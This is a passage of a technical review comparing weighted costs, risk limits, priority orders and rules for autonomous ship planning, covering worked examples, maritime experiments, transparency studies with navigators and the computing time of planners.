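With the limit, the ship takes less time in good visibility and more in fog, while its risk stays the same. With the weight, both time and risk change with visibility. To reproduce the limit's decisions, the designer would have to set the weight to 2 in very good visibility and 8 in fog. The two methods can therefore be made to agree on a single decision, but they lead to different decisions if the ship keeps the same settings from day to day, even though this problem is convex throughout.

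Neither pattern is better in every way. If the three conditions are equally common, a weight of 4.33 gives the same average risk as the limit and an average transit of 57 minutes instead of 58, but the risk in fog is then 6.8. The limit makes the average transit a minute or two longer, but people near the ship in fog face the same risk as in the other conditions.

### Why no weight selects B

The coastal vessel has four separate options and cannot blend them. A has a lower total than B when the weight w is below 1.25, because 40 + 20w is then less than 55 + 8w. C has a lower total than B when w is above 0.83, because 60 + 2w is then less than 55 + 8w. These ranges overlap, so at any weight at least one of A and C has a lower total than B, although neither is both faster and safer than B.

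A vessel that takes A on a quarter of its transits and C on the rest averages 55 minutes, the same as B, but its average risk is 6.5 instead of 8. On a graph of time against risk, B is therefore on the higher-risk side of the straight line from A to C. Minimising a weighted sum only finds options that no mixture of other options can beat, so it cannot select B, although a limit on each transit can.

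Gaps of this kind are common at sea because many choices have no workable middle option. A ship can pass north or south of an island, but a path halfway between the two runs aground. Similarly, a ship runs one engine or two, and leaves before the ferry or after it. Small adjustments of speed and distance are more likely to be close to convex, so the results of using a weight and using a limit should differ more in high-level decisions than in the fine shaping of a path.

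A single cost function can still lead to B if it is nonlinear in the risk. If the vessel minimises t + 0.06r², the totals are 64.0 for A, 58.8 for B, 60.2 for C and 180.1 for D, so it chooses B. A designer can also write a limit as a cost that jumps to an enormous value above *R*. Almost any decision rule can be written as a single cost in this way, so describing a rule as one tells us little about it. The argument from expected utility supports a cost that is linear in the probability of an accident, and neither of these costs is.

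A rule such as "Stay 500 m from any shoal" is a limit on distance, so a penalty on closeness reproduces it only under the same conditions in which a penalty on risk reproduces a limit on risk.

### Weights that adjust themselves

If the limit applies only to average risk and the vessel may choose at random, limits and weights correspond again, because mixtures of A and C fill the gap between them. For an average risk of 10, the matching weight is 10/9, or about 1.11. At this weight, the cost function gives 62.2 minutes for both A and C and 63.9 for B. Every mixture of A and C also averages 62.2 minutes, so the limit is still needed to determine how often the vessel should take each one.

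Many methods for learning under constraints rely on this link. They raise the weight when the system exceeds the limit and lower it when the system is below the limit. Suppose the coastal vessel's weight starts at 1.2 and, after each transit, rises by 0.01 for every unit of risk above 10 or falls by 0.01 for every unit below. The vessel then takes C, C, A, C, A, C, A, C, A, which brings the weight back to 1.2, and the cycle repeats. The average risk is exactly 10, with the same split between A and C as under the random policy described earlier. The vessel never takes B, the fastest option that would keep the risk of every transit below 10.

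In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), Chen Tessler, Daniel Mankowitz and Shie Mannor compared an adjustable weight with fixed ones by training simulated robots to move while keeping their average motor torque below a limit. A fixed weight that suited one robot did not carry over to others, whereas the adjustable weight started from the same limit each time. This supports the designers' complaint that weights need retuning for every situation. It is weaker evidence that the methods lead to different decisions, because a longer search might have found a fixed weight for each robot that worked as well. Exceeding a torque limit is also much less serious than risking an accident, since a simulated robot can do it thousands of times during training without harming anyone.

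### A priority order as one number

A large enough weight reproduces a strict priority order whenever the number of options is finite. For the coastal vessel, any weight on risk above 120 ranks the options D, C, B, A, as a strict order does. The threshold is set by C and D, which differ by 120 minutes and 1 unit of risk. If the risk of D were 1.99 instead of 1, the weight would have to exceed 12,000, so a weight that reproduces the order for one list of options may not do so for another.

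With a continuous range of risks and times, no weight is large enough. However large *w* is, the ship would accept some tiny added risk for a long enough time saving. Nor does any other formula work, as the economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954. The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose some function gives every combination of risk and time a score, and the ship always prefers the higher score.
2. At any given risk, a 40-minute transit beats a 60-minute one. The two scores therefore have a gap between them, and every such gap contains a fraction, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers.
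3. A lower risk always wins, so the 60-minute transit at the lower risk scores higher than the 40-minute transit at the higher risk. The gaps for different risks therefore never overlap, and each contains a different fraction.
4. There would then have to be at least as many fractions as possible risks. But mathematicians can put all the fractions in a numbered list, and no such list can contain every value in a continuous range. The function therefore cannot exist.

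This matters less in practice than it may seem. A designer can round risk to whole units and minimise 1,000r + t, where r is the rounded risk and t is the transit time in minutes. As long as every transit takes less than 1,000 minutes, the option with the lower rounded risk is always preferred, and time decides only between options with equal rounded risk. If the weight on risk is very large, the minutes may be lost when the program adds them to the risk term, because computers store a limited number of digits. Comparing risks first and times second avoids this problem.

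With a tolerance, the equivalence fails even for four options. When the tolerance is 6, the coastal vessel takes C if D is available and B if D is not. If each option had a fixed score, removing D, which the vessel was not going to take, could not change its choice. So no single cost, linear or nonlinear, that depends only on an option's own time and risk can reproduce this behaviour.

### Whether one reward is enough

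Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system maximises a reward instead of minimising a cost, have had a related dispute. David Silver, Satinder Singh and colleagues (2021) argued in *Reward is enough* that maximising a single reward in a rich environment could produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. Peter Vamplew, Benjamin Smith and colleagues (2022) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that many problems have several conflicting aims, and that a system should represent these separately.

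For a ship choosing between four transits, the relevant part of the dispute is whether one number can express what the owner wants, though much of the dispute is about how intelligence could arise. One number can do this if the owner's preferences meet the four conditions of expected utility theory. Preferences based on a limit do not always meet them, and this can lead to a change of plan.

Suppose the coastal vessel will make its transit only if a lock opens, which has a 50% chance. While it waits, a plan to take A meets a risk limit of 10, because A has a risk of 20 but half the time the vessel goes nowhere. When the lock opens, the risk of the plan rises to 20 and the vessel has to switch to B, even though the plan already allowed for the lock opening. A single cost ranks A and B the same way before and after the lock opens, because the 50% chance applies to both.

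A designer can prevent the switch by always calculating the risk as if the transit were certain to go ahead. The designer then has to specify when the risk counts, which is unnecessary with a weight. This is a fair point in favour of a single cost. Supporters of a limit can answer that the person in a kayak on the far side of the lock is exposed only if the vessel sails, so the limit should apply to the risk after the lock opens.

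### Comparisons on the water

The mathematics shows that the methods can lead to different decisions. Experiments are needed to measure how often this happens on real voyages and how much the decisions differ, but few exist.

Kristensen, Skjetne and Utne (2024) addressed this question most directly in *Comparison of methods for using risk information in path planning for autonomous surface vessels*. According to Gezer and colleagues, the paper compares several ways of providing the same risk information to a planner. The information has to be the same, because otherwise a different route could result from a different risk model rather than a different method.

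Kristensen and colleagues (2025) instead varied the risk metric that an autonomous surface vehicle used to plan its path while following an autonomous underwater vehicle. The metrics were expected economic loss, individual risk and the probability of a hazardous event. They ran simulations and then field trials in the Trondheimsfjord in Norway, and each metric influenced the planned path. The field trials make this stronger evidence than simulation alone.

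An invented example shows how the choice of metric can matter this much. A vessel can take one of three routes. Economic loss covers only property damage, and individual risk is the probability that the most exposed person dies.

| Route | Events per 100,000 transits | Damage per event | Chance that an event kills this person | Expected loss per transit | Individual risk per 100,000 transits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
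| Past rocks | 20 | €100,000 | 0 | €20 | **0** |
| Past kayaks | 10 | €20,000 | 5% | **€2** | 0.5 |
| Past a fish farm | **5** | €1,000,000 | 1% | €50 | 0.05 |

Three vessels that put risk first and use the same risk model choose different routes because they minimise different measures of risk. The one that minimises the probability of an event passes the fish farm, the one that minimises expected loss passes the kayaks, and the one that minimises individual risk passes the rocks.

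Designers tend to state costs in money and limits in probabilities of death or loss, so a comparison between a typical cost and a typical limit varies both the metric and the method. If the routes differed, researchers could not tell which of the two was the cause. Utne found no settled choice of metric for autonomous systems, so researchers cannot avoid the problem by adopting a standard one.

The weight sweep in *Risk-Aware Obstacle Avoidance Algorithm for Real-Time Applications* compares different versions of one method. Its risk-only setting is close to a strict priority order, except that path length never breaks a tie. That setting often reduced the probability of a hazardous event by an order of magnitude compared with the shortest path, but led to longer detours. The averages across the five weights look like a convex trade-off. A sweep over weights tends to produce such a curve whatever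 the options are, because it skips any option like B, so the curve doesn't show that a limit would add nothing. Finding out whether such options exist would require running the planner with limits as well.

They left limits on acceptable risk to later work. A planner by Gezer and colleagues, largely the same team, includes such a limit, but its case study examines computing time and the risk map and does not show how the routes would change without the limit. The two planners also differ in other ways, including the severity levels and the penalty on turns, so comparing their published results would not isolate the limit's effect.

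The sweep also shows how many trials such a comparison would need. The mean event probabilities at distance weights of 0.3 and 0.5 differed by only 0.013. With 50 trials per weight and standard deviations of about 0.1, this difference has a standard error of 0.020, so it could easily be due to chance. Detecting a real difference of that size with 80% probability would take about 940 trials per weight, which is feasible in a simulator but probably not in a field campaign.

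The maritime evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. The publication list on NTNU's staff page, *Susanna Dybwad Kristensen*, includes both Kristensen studies and a 2026 doctoral thesis on risk-based decision-making for autonomous surface vessels, supervised by Utne. Utne also co-authored both Kristensen studies, the weight sweep and the harbour planner. Researchers who share risk models and test areas may also share assumptions, and no one has yet shown that their results hold for other fleets and waters.

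Priority orders and constraints have also been compared in safe reinforcement learning, where Skalse and colleagues ran grid and road-junction experiments and found that the result depended on the environment. A result from one harbour could likewise apply only to that harbour.

To compare the methods fairly, researchers would use one risk model and one metric, and tune the weight, the limit and the tolerance until all three methods gave the same average risk over a set of training voyages. They would then run each method on new voyages, some with gradual choices and some with all-or-nothing ones, and compare the delays and the risk on the worst days. Without the tuning, a method with a cautious weight would look safer than one with a loose limit only because its designers had chosen a more cautious setting.

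## Whether people can follow the decision

The same choice can have very different explanations, depending on the method used. The coastal vessel takes option C whether it uses a weight of 5, a limit of 5, a tolerance of 2, or the earlier rules on clearance and speed. A supervisor ashore who asks why it did not take the faster option B would get a different answer in each case.

Transparency in such a system can mean that a designer can state in advance how it will choose, an operator can see why it chose the current action, or an investigator can work out afterwards what happened. A system may offer one of these without the others. If the owner publishes the weight of 5 but the supervisor's screen shows only the route, the supervisor can know the policy but cannot see why the system chose that route. An investigator cannot check the choice afterwards if the vessel keeps no record of the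 options it rejected. With a neural network, engineers may be able to replay every calculation from a good log and still be unable to state what policy it follows.

Operators must also be able to act on what they learn. Madsen and Kim (2024), in *A state-of-the-art review of AI decision transparency for autonomous shipping*, argue that alternatives to the system's decision should be easy to carry out.

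### Four reasons for choosing C

| Method | Why not B? | Why not D? |
|---|---|---|
| Single cost, weight of 5 | C takes 5 minutes longer but avoids 6 units of risk, which count as 30 minutes | D avoids 1 more unit, which counts as 5 minutes, but takes 120 minutes longer |
| Risk limit of 5 | B has a risk of 8 | D meets the limit, but C is faster |
| Priority order, tolerance of 2 | B's risk is 7 above that of the safest option | C's risk is only 1 above that of D, and C is faster |
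| Fixed rules | B passes the harbour entrance at 12 knots, and the maximum is 10 | D complies, but C is faster |

A supervisor can check how the limit or the rule applies to B by comparing two numbers. With the single cost, the supervisor also has to accept that a unit of risk is worth five minutes. But the single cost shows how close the choice was. C beats B by 25 minutes, so a small change in either estimate would not alter the result.

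A change of mode needs a different kind of explanation. "The vessel slowed down because the estimate reached 15 and the threshold is 10" explains the vessel's speed but not its route.

### Where the reasons become hard to follow

The single cost is easy to explain here because it has only two terms. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for explaining the decisions of a collision avoidance system with seven cost terms, including collision risk, compliance with the COLREGs, and departures from the planned course and speed. The method compares the proposed manoeuvre with an alternative, such as a turn to port, and finds the term on which the proposed manoeuvre has the largest advantage. It then expresses that term as something navigators already use, such as the distance at closest approach or the number of a traffic rule.

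One term may not be the whole reason, as these invented costs show:

| Term | Proposed manoeuvre | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 10 | 14 |
| Traffic rules | 0 | 3 |
| Departure from planned course | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 18 |

The supervisor would learn that the proposed manoeuvre keeps a greater distance from the other ship, but not that the choice depends on the traffic-rule term. Without that term, the totals would be 16 and 15, and the system would choose the alternative. Showing every term would reveal this, but the supervisor would have more to read while the ships are approaching each other.

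When the list of rules is long, a complete priority order makes choices easier to explain. To explain a choice between two options, the system only has to name the highest-ranked rule on which they differ, even if it has the 200 driving rules that Censi and colleagues thought a car might need. Predicting the choice is harder, because nobody can keep 200 ranked rules in mind. Tolerances make prediction harder still. With a tolerance of 6, the coastal vessel switches from C to B when D closes, although a supervisor who looks only at B and C will see no change in either.

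Temporal logic can identify the condition that failed. In the earlier crossing example, the 20° turn was large enough but failed the distance condition by a margin of 21 seconds. Few navigators would know how to interpret that figure, so a display should instead show that the ships would pass 182 m apart when the rule requires 500 m.

People can see that a plan exceeds a limit without understanding the quantity being limited. For example, the harbour planner of Gezer and colleagues might reject a path because its risk index is 0.18 and the limit is 0.15. The supervisor can follow that comparison but can't tell from it how likely an accident is, because the index is an uncalibrated score.

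With two thresholds, the system's current action may depend on earlier risk estimates as well as the current one. In the earlier fog example, the vessel started at normal speed with an estimate of 8, but at minute 7 it was travelling slowly with an estimate of 7. The display has to show that the estimate rose above 10 and has not yet fallen below 6, or the slow speed will look like a mistake.

### Two claims about cost functions

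NTNU's *Approach* describes the Autosea project's collision avoidance system as having "a high degree of transparency", although the system encodes risk in "sophisticated cost functions". The system has separate parts for tracking other ships and for choosing a manoeuvre. *Approach* contrasts this design with end-to-end learning, in which one neural network learns every step from the sensors to the actuators. If an Autosea ship turned to avoid a vessel that was not there, engineers could look at the tracks and see that the error arose before the cost function was applied. The project completed several full-scale collision avoidance experiments in 2017 and 2018, but *Approach* offers no evidence that operators could follow the system's choices.

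Kaya and colleagues seem to take the opposite view in *Risk-Aware Obstacle Avoidance Algorithm for Real-Time Applications*. They argue that planners typically include risk as a fixed cost or heuristic, which makes it less transparent and harder to adapt during planning. This claim, too, is an argument and not a test result. For example, if a planner gives a stretch of water a cost of 30, that could stand for a 3% chance of a loss of 1,000 or a 30% chance of a loss of 100, and nobody can tell which once the planner keeps only the 30. Kaya and colleagues' own planner still uses a weighted cost, but it also stores the probability of a hazardous event at each point it searches.

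The two claims are compatible because they involve different comparisons. A modular system with a cost function is easier to inspect than a single neural network, and easier still if it keeps the probabilities and consequences as well as the total cost.

### Reading a risk map from the search tree

The planner of Gezer and colleagues stores the full output of the Bayesian network at every point in its search tree, not only a risk index. Suppose three points all have an index of 0.12, which comes entirely from grounding at the first, entirely from collision at the second, and about equally from both at the third. The index alone would not distinguish these points, even though waiting for traffic to pass can reduce the risk of collision but not the risk of grounding on a shoal.

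After a search, the planner interpolates the stored values onto a grid and smooths them to produce a map of the combined risk and a separate map for each hazardous event. In the simulated entry to Kristiansund harbour, a user can select a point and see the network's estimated probabilities of grounding and collision there. If the route bends away from an area where grounding is the main risk, the user can see that this is probably the reason. Gezer and colleagues suggest that a remote control centre could also use the map.

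The map has some limits as an explanation:

- **It belongs to the paths searched.** Each value depends on the heading and arrival time of the path that led to the point. A supervisor who takes over and crosses the same water in another direction, or ten minutes later, may face a different risk.
- **It can miss the hazard behind a peak.** The planner stores the network's output only for the last place it checks on each connection between points. If the highest risk occurs halfway along, the stored output may not show what caused it.
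- **It leaves out the traffic rules.** The planner does not consider the COLREGs, so the map cannot warn a supervisor that the route passes another vessel on the forbidden side.

The stored output also includes the factors behind each event, such as traffic and depth, but it does not show how much each one matters. To find out, someone has to change one factor and rerun the network. In the small network from the first section, a ship at high speed in dense traffic had 3.9 unsafe updates per 1,000 encounters. Light traffic would reduce this to 1.6 and a lower speed to 2.0, so traffic mattered slightly more than speed.

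The tree could also help an accident investigator, although Gezer and colleagues do not propose this use. Because the planner samples points at random, a second run on the same data may produce a different route, but a saved tree shows what the planner evaluated in the original run. The investigator would also need the sensor data, the weights, the limit and the version of the network in use that day.

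### Experiments with navigators

No experiment appears to have compared how well people understand costs, limits, priorities and rules. Researchers have mostly tested how much of a system's reasoning to display. They usually measure situation awareness, which has three levels: noticing what is there, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next.

*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) reports the most informative experiment. In it, 34 navigators had to interpret the output of an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. They saw 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, on displays with four levels of transparency. The levels differed in what they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. Van de Merwe's thesis,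 *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, describes the preparation, which included observing and interviewing 11 navigators to find out what information they need and refining the display in workshops with five.

More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding to their mental workload. Complex traffic generally made the task harder at every level of transparency, but with more transparency, the navigators understood complex situations as well as simple ones. However, they took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display included its reasoning. That delay matters for a supervisor who has 40 seconds to act, as in the earlier handover example.

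*Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2024) reports less consistent results from nautical students and licensed navigators in a simulator. The participants preferred displays that helped them predict what would happen next, but the added information did not improve every level of situation awareness. The researchers also observed a tendency towards passive decisions, which is worrying in people whose job is to step in when the system is wrong.

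Research on nuclear control rooms gives similar grounds for caution. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that crews benefited when displays showed what automated components were doing. But they warn against assuming the same benefit for automation that acts more like an agent, and a ship that plans its own route is closer to that kind of automation.

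### When people accept the advice

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested an aid that chooses between turns using a single cost. It adds equally weighted penalties for passing too close, departing from the original course and breaking the collision rules, then recommends the turn with the lower total. In the first experiment, 72 psychology students knew which factors the aid used but not its formula. They followed 61% of its correct recommendations to turn left, although turning left went against the rules they had learned.

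Pharmer and colleagues compare this with 48% in an earlier study, where the aid did not account for the rules, and conclude that the explanation made students more willing to follow good advice. The evidence is weak because both the aid and the instructions changed between the studies, and because elsewhere in the paper they give the earlier figure as 63%.

Their second experiment is a cleaner test, because half of the 56 students saw a confidence score with each recommendation and the other half did not. The students with scores followed 75% of the recommendations to turn, compared with 72% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The scores themselves may be part of the reason:

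| Difficulty | Correct recommendations | Confidence shown |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 of 9 | 75–80% |
| Moderate | 8 of 11 | 70–74% |
| Difficult | 7 of 12 | 65–69% |

The aid was always right in easy cases and little better than chance in difficult ones, but the scores differed by only about ten percentage points between the two. Even students who paid close attention to the scores would have learned little about when to overrule the aid.

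Officers may understand a manoeuvre and still reject it. Jose and colleagues showed four experienced officers videos of traffic encounters with explanations, and asked whether they would accept the system's proposal. The officers found the explanations useful, particularly with several ships around, but were less sure that they had enough information to decide. In one encounter with two oncoming vessels, three of the four declined the proposal. They wanted to contact the other ships and agree on a manoeuvre that breaks a COLREGs rule, but the system could not arrange this. The officers could pause and rewind the videos, so the study does not show whether the explanations would help under time pressure. Jose and colleagues recommend comparing these explanations with other kinds in realistic simulators or remote operations centres.

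There also appears to be no evidence from people who supervise ships remotely for a living. The closest recent work, *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026), surveyed seafarers and nautical students and received 66 complete responses, about half of them from captains or officers of the watch. Respondents judged two traffic scenarios from images, then saw an assistant's decision with scores for how much speed and rudder had influenced it. Most said the output was easy to understand, but few changed their minds. They had little reason to, since the assistant was always right and most of them had already judged the situation correctly.

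The survey therefore cannot show whether such scores would help someone notice a bad decision. Some respondents worried about this, citing failed sensors and faulty input. If a ship's position estimate is off by 200 m, its system can display a clear and consistent reason for steering onto a shoal. The supervisor could catch the error only if the display also showed the position data, or if another source, such as a camera, contradicted that data.

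## Whether the decision can be computed in time

The computer has to evaluate the risk model and search for the best option while the ship can still act on the decision. The coastal vessel has only four options, so once each has a transit time and a risk, a computer can apply a weight, a limit or a priority order almost instantly. Nearly all the time goes into estimating the risks. A planner that builds its own routes has far more options than it could ever list, and finding a route can take less than a second or several minutes, depending on the method.

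### One risk estimate

A computer can calculate a probability in a Bayesian network by adding up the probabilities of every combination of values the unobserved variables can take. Four two-state variables have 16 combinations, and thirty have more than a billion. Gezer and colleagues cite proofs that calculating such probabilities is NP-hard, even approximately, so no known method is fast for every network, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

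Many networks are much easier than the worst case because each variable depends directly on only a few others. If thirty two-state variables form a chain, the computer can sum out the first, pass the result to the second and continue to the end, which takes about 120 multiplications. The amount of computation depends mainly on the largest table the computer has to build, which has only four entries for the chain. If twenty three-state variables all influence the same variable directly, the table has to cover about 3.5 billion combinations of their states. Treewidth, the usual measure of this difficulty, is low for chains and high for densely connected networks.

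Designers can keep the tables small by adding intermediate variables. The network of Gezer and colleagues first condenses the evidence on each aspect of the situation, such as the waterway, into one assessment, either negligible or critical. One risk calculation, including preparing the inputs and computing the risk index, takes about 0.19 milliseconds. Gezer and colleagues advise designers to measure this time because no general method can predict it from a network's structure.

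### How large a search fits the deadline

Gezer and colleagues approximate the planner's run time as

T = Q · t_r

where *Q* is the number of risk calculations and *t_r* is the average duration of one. Each new point in the search tree has to be compared with its neighbours, which are the existing points within a radius ℓ. In a tree of *n* points, there are on average πℓ²n/A of them, where *A* is the navigable area. Each neighbour gives two possible connections, one leading to the new point and one leading back from it. Adding these up while the tree grows to *N* points gives

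Q ≈ κ · m · (πℓ²/A) · N²

where κ is the share of connections that reach the risk model and *m* is the average number of places checked on each. The count grows with the square of *N* because later points have more neighbours.

The deadline is the time the ship needs to cover one 50 m step of the tree at 3 m/s, or 16.7 seconds. About 88,000 risk calculations fit into that time, and the measured runs reached this number at roughly 1,640 points. A slower risk model reduces the size of the tree by the square root of the slowdown:

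| Duration of one risk calculation | Calculations in 16.7 s | Largest tree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 ms | 88,000 | 1,640 points |
| 1.9 ms | 8,800 | 520 points |
| 19 ms | 880 | 160 points |

If the calculation is ten times slower, the tree can therefore have about a third as many points. The deadline also depends on the ship's speed. At 6 m/s it is 8.3 seconds, which is enough time for only about 1,160 points.

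These figures come from a simulation with one small network on an unspecified computer, so they illustrate how to size a planner but don't establish what another ship could achieve. They also exclude the planner's other work and use an average duration, so a designer should leave some margin. With the 1,500 points used in the case study's main settings, the risk calculations would take about 14 seconds.

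Even a planner that meets its deadline works with old information. The ship follows its current plan while it computes the next one from a snapshot of the surroundings. If each search takes 16.7 seconds, the snapshot is 16.7 seconds old when the ship starts to follow the new plan and 33 seconds old when the next plan replaces it. A nearby ferry moving at 6 m/s covers 200 m in those 33 seconds. The planner allows for this movement only if the ferry holds its course.

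### Searching with a cost or a limit

A smooth cost is usually the easiest to minimise. The solver finds the direction in which the cost falls and adjusts the route that way until no small change lowers the cost further. It may therefore stop at the best route north of an island even though a route to the south is better. *Receding Fixed-Horizon Optimization for Near-Time-Optimal Trajectory Planning and Control* (2025) warns that standard nonlinear solvers also have unpredictable computing times, which may make them unsuitable for use on board.

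Obstacles make the problem non-convex, with or without a chance constraint. An exact planner can use binary (0-or-1) variables to record which side of an obstacle the ship is on at each step. With one four-sided shoal and 15 steps, there are 4¹⁵, or more than a billion, ways to assign the sides. Branch and bound avoids trying them all. It solves a series of convex subproblems and can discard any group of assignments that cannot beat the best plan so far, as *Integration of a Graph-Based Path Planner and Mixed-Integer MPC for Robot Navigation* (2025) explains. It is still very slow in the worst case, and *ADMM-based Continuous Trajectory Optimization in Graphs of Convex Sets* (2026) describes the approach as limited to small problems.

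Typical cases can be much faster than the worst case. In *Temporal Cascading of Planning and Control for Quadrotor MPC* (2025), such a planner took less than a second with 50 obstacles, but it had no chance constraint. If position errors are Gaussian, a chance constraint may add little computing time, because the planner only has to enlarge each obstacle by the margin described earlier.

Planning with chance constraints that rely on sampled disturbances takes much longer. *Domain-Aware Machine Learning for Accelerating MILP-Based Motion Planning with Temporal Logic* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports solution times for the commercial solver Gurobi on 2.4 GHz Xeon processors, with a 15-minute cutoff. In 100 test problems, a robot had to avoid an obstacle and reach two areas in order within 15 steps. With 20 sampled disturbances, Gurobi took 228 seconds on average. Some of that time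 is due to the timing requirements rather than the chance constraint.

Twenty samples are also too few for a strict limit. For a permitted failure probability of δ, the method requires at least (K + 1)(1 − δ) of the *K* samples to succeed. With 20 samples and δ below 4.8%, more than 20 would have to succeed, which is impossible. Meeting the coastal vessel's limit of 10 in 100,000 would require at least 9,999 samples, and each sample adds more variables to the problem.

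A five-minute search is acceptable when planning a 300-hour ocean voyage, but not when another ship is five minutes away. Nuñez and colleagues stopped their ocean-routing search after 300 seconds, while two other methods took 392 and 952 seconds on an Atlantic route. These runs used the average of 50 forecasts instead of the worst cases. A CVaR limit needs the same 50 evaluations of each stretch, so it should take about as long.

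### Searching with priorities or rules

The usual way to apply a priority order is to run one optimisation per level, with each result constraining the next. Halder and colleagues compared this with their single-number version, which needs only one optimisation. They ran both with the same solver on 1,750 road scenarios, using 12 ranked rules, 15 steps of 0.2 seconds and an AMD Threadripper PRO 5975WX processor. The level-by-level version took 4.9 seconds on average and the single optimisation took 0.38 seconds. Both times exceed the 0.2 seconds that the simulated car drives before replanning, so a real car would need a faster computer or would have to replan less often.

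Temporal logic adds its own binary variables. Suppose a rule requires the ship to be off a collision course at some time in the next 200 seconds. A common encoding uses one binary variable per time step to mark when the condition holds, which takes 21 variables with 10-second steps and 201 with one-second steps. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) notes that the number grows with the complexity of the formula, the length of the trajectory and the fineness of the steps. The binary variables remain when risk is added. In *Belief Space Planning for Risk Signal Temporal Logic via Mixed-Integer Convex Programming* (2026), they select the conditions that have to hold.

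Cai and colleagues also timed temporal-logic problems on the same processors. A robot had to avoid two obstacles and visit one target from each of five pairs within 30 steps, and each problem had 2,801 binary variables. Solving one took 162 seconds on average. A quarter of the problems took less than 21 seconds and another quarter took more than 177, so a ship with a fixed deadline has to plan for the slow cases.

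Checking a given path against a rule is far quicker than searching for a path that satisfies it. Halder and colleagues evaluated their lane-keeping rule for one trajectory in less than two microseconds. A ship that chooses from a short list of manoeuvres can therefore apply formal rules without solving an integer program.

| Search | Problem size | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost with a risk limit | Tree of 1,640 points | 16.7 s | Gezer and colleagues |
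| Exact obstacle avoidance, no chance constraint | 50 obstacles | Under 1 s | *Temporal Cascading of Planning and Control for Quadrotor MPC* |
| Chance constraint | 20 samples, 15 steps | 228 s on average | Cai and colleagues |
| Ocean route with safety limits | 50 forecasts | Stopped at 300 s | Nuñez and colleagues |
| Priority order, level by level | 12 rules, 15 steps | 4.9 s on average | Halder and colleagues |
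| Priority order as one number | 12 rules, 15 steps | 0.38 s on average | Halder and colleagues |
| Temporal logic, integer program | 2 obstacles, 10 targets, 30 steps | 162 s on average | Cai and colleagues |

Only the two priority-order rows compare methods on the same problem and computer. The other differences may come as much from the problem, the solver or the hardware as from the role of risk.

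### Switching

A mode switch needs very little computing during the voyage, at most one simulation of the fallback per check. Verifying the fallback in advance takes much more. Testing it from every combination of 50 values each for two position coordinates, heading, speed and turning rate would involve about 312 million starting states and take 3.6 days at one millisecond per state. Adding 50 wind speeds and 50 wind directions would increase that to about 25 years on the same computer. Mathematical proofs can avoid testing every state, while checking the fallback during the voyage moves some of the computing to a time when the system must decide quickly.

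### Faster methods and their price

A precomputed table can replace inference in a small network. Gezer and colleagues list seven observable inputs, five with five states and two with two states, which gives 12,500 combinations. If the network's other inputs stay fixed, a computer could calculate all the answers before departure in about 2.4 seconds. The table would lose no accuracy, because the network already sorts its inputs into these states. But five more five-state inputs would raise the preparation time to about two hours, and another five to about nine months. Engineers would also have to rebuild the table whenever they changed the network.

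Sampling does not guarantee finding the best option, or any option. The method of Nuñez and colleagues found a route in every Atlantic run but failed once in the Pacific runs. However, sampling can handle costs that change abruptly. For ships, *Particle Swarm Optimization for Dynamic Risk-Aware Path Following for Autonomous Ships* (2022) found that particle swarm optimisation performed similarly to predictive control with a gradient-based solver, and suggests that it could also handle separate machinery modes.

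Sampling is less suitable for estimating small probabilities. Estimating a probability of 10 in 100,000 with a standard error of 10% of that value takes about a million independent simulator runs. A planner that did this for each candidate route would miss almost any deadline.

Convex approximations exclude some safe water. *Square Root-Factorized Covariance Steering* (2026) replaces a round obstacle with a straight boundary that moves over time, so the vehicle cannot use the free space beyond the boundary. Enclosing an obstacle in a simple shape also excludes free space. A circle around a breakwater 400 m long and 20 m wide must have a radius of just over 200 m, so it covers almost 16 times the breakwater's area and may block a usable channel beside it. Simple shapes can still help the planner find a path. In the quadrotor simulations, when the planner used the exact shape of cubic obstacles,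 the drone got stuck. When the planner enclosed the cubes in spheres, the drone got past them, though at a large distance.

The rounding that lets Halder and colleagues use a single number also makes the result somewhat less accurate. In one example with eight rules and five levels for each, rounding increased the violation by up to 0.9 per rule on average, on a scale up to 10. Using more levels reduced the error.

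A learned surrogate is a model trained to imitate a slower calculation. *Stochastic Neural Signed Swept Volume for Real-time Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) uses a neural network as a surrogate to plan a robot arm's motion. A surrogate can be wrong in situations unlike its training data. Small errors also matter when the risk limit is low, because a surrogate whose estimates are typically off by 100 in 100,000 cannot be used to enforce a limit of 10 in 100,000.

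Machine learning can also guide an exact solver without replacing its calculations. Cai and colleagues trained a network to choose which variables the solver should try first. This cut the average solving time by 14%, to 195 seconds, for the chance-constrained problems and by 20%, to 130 seconds, for the temporal logic problems. The solver kept its guarantees, but these times are still too long for avoiding a nearby ship.

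### When the solver misses its deadline

The final deadline for a solver is the same as for an operator ashore: the last moment at which the fallback can still succeed. A separate timer should enforce it, because a solver that has stalled cannot be relied on to stop itself. When time runs out, the ship can go through these steps:

1. Take the best plan found so far, if it passes all the safety checks that a finished plan would have to pass.
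2. Otherwise, check the rest of the current plan against the latest observations, and keep following it if it is still acceptable.
3. Otherwise, start the fallback.

The first step works with solvers that improve a complete plan as they go, but a plan taken before the solver finishes may have a high cost. In a second experiment by Cai and colleagues, the best chance-constrained plan that the solver SCIP found in 15 minutes was on average 43% away from the reference cost. Solving a priority order level by level takes 4.9 seconds on average for 12 levels. If the ship interrupts it after two seconds, it has probably completed only about four levels, so the plan doesn't take the lower ones into account.

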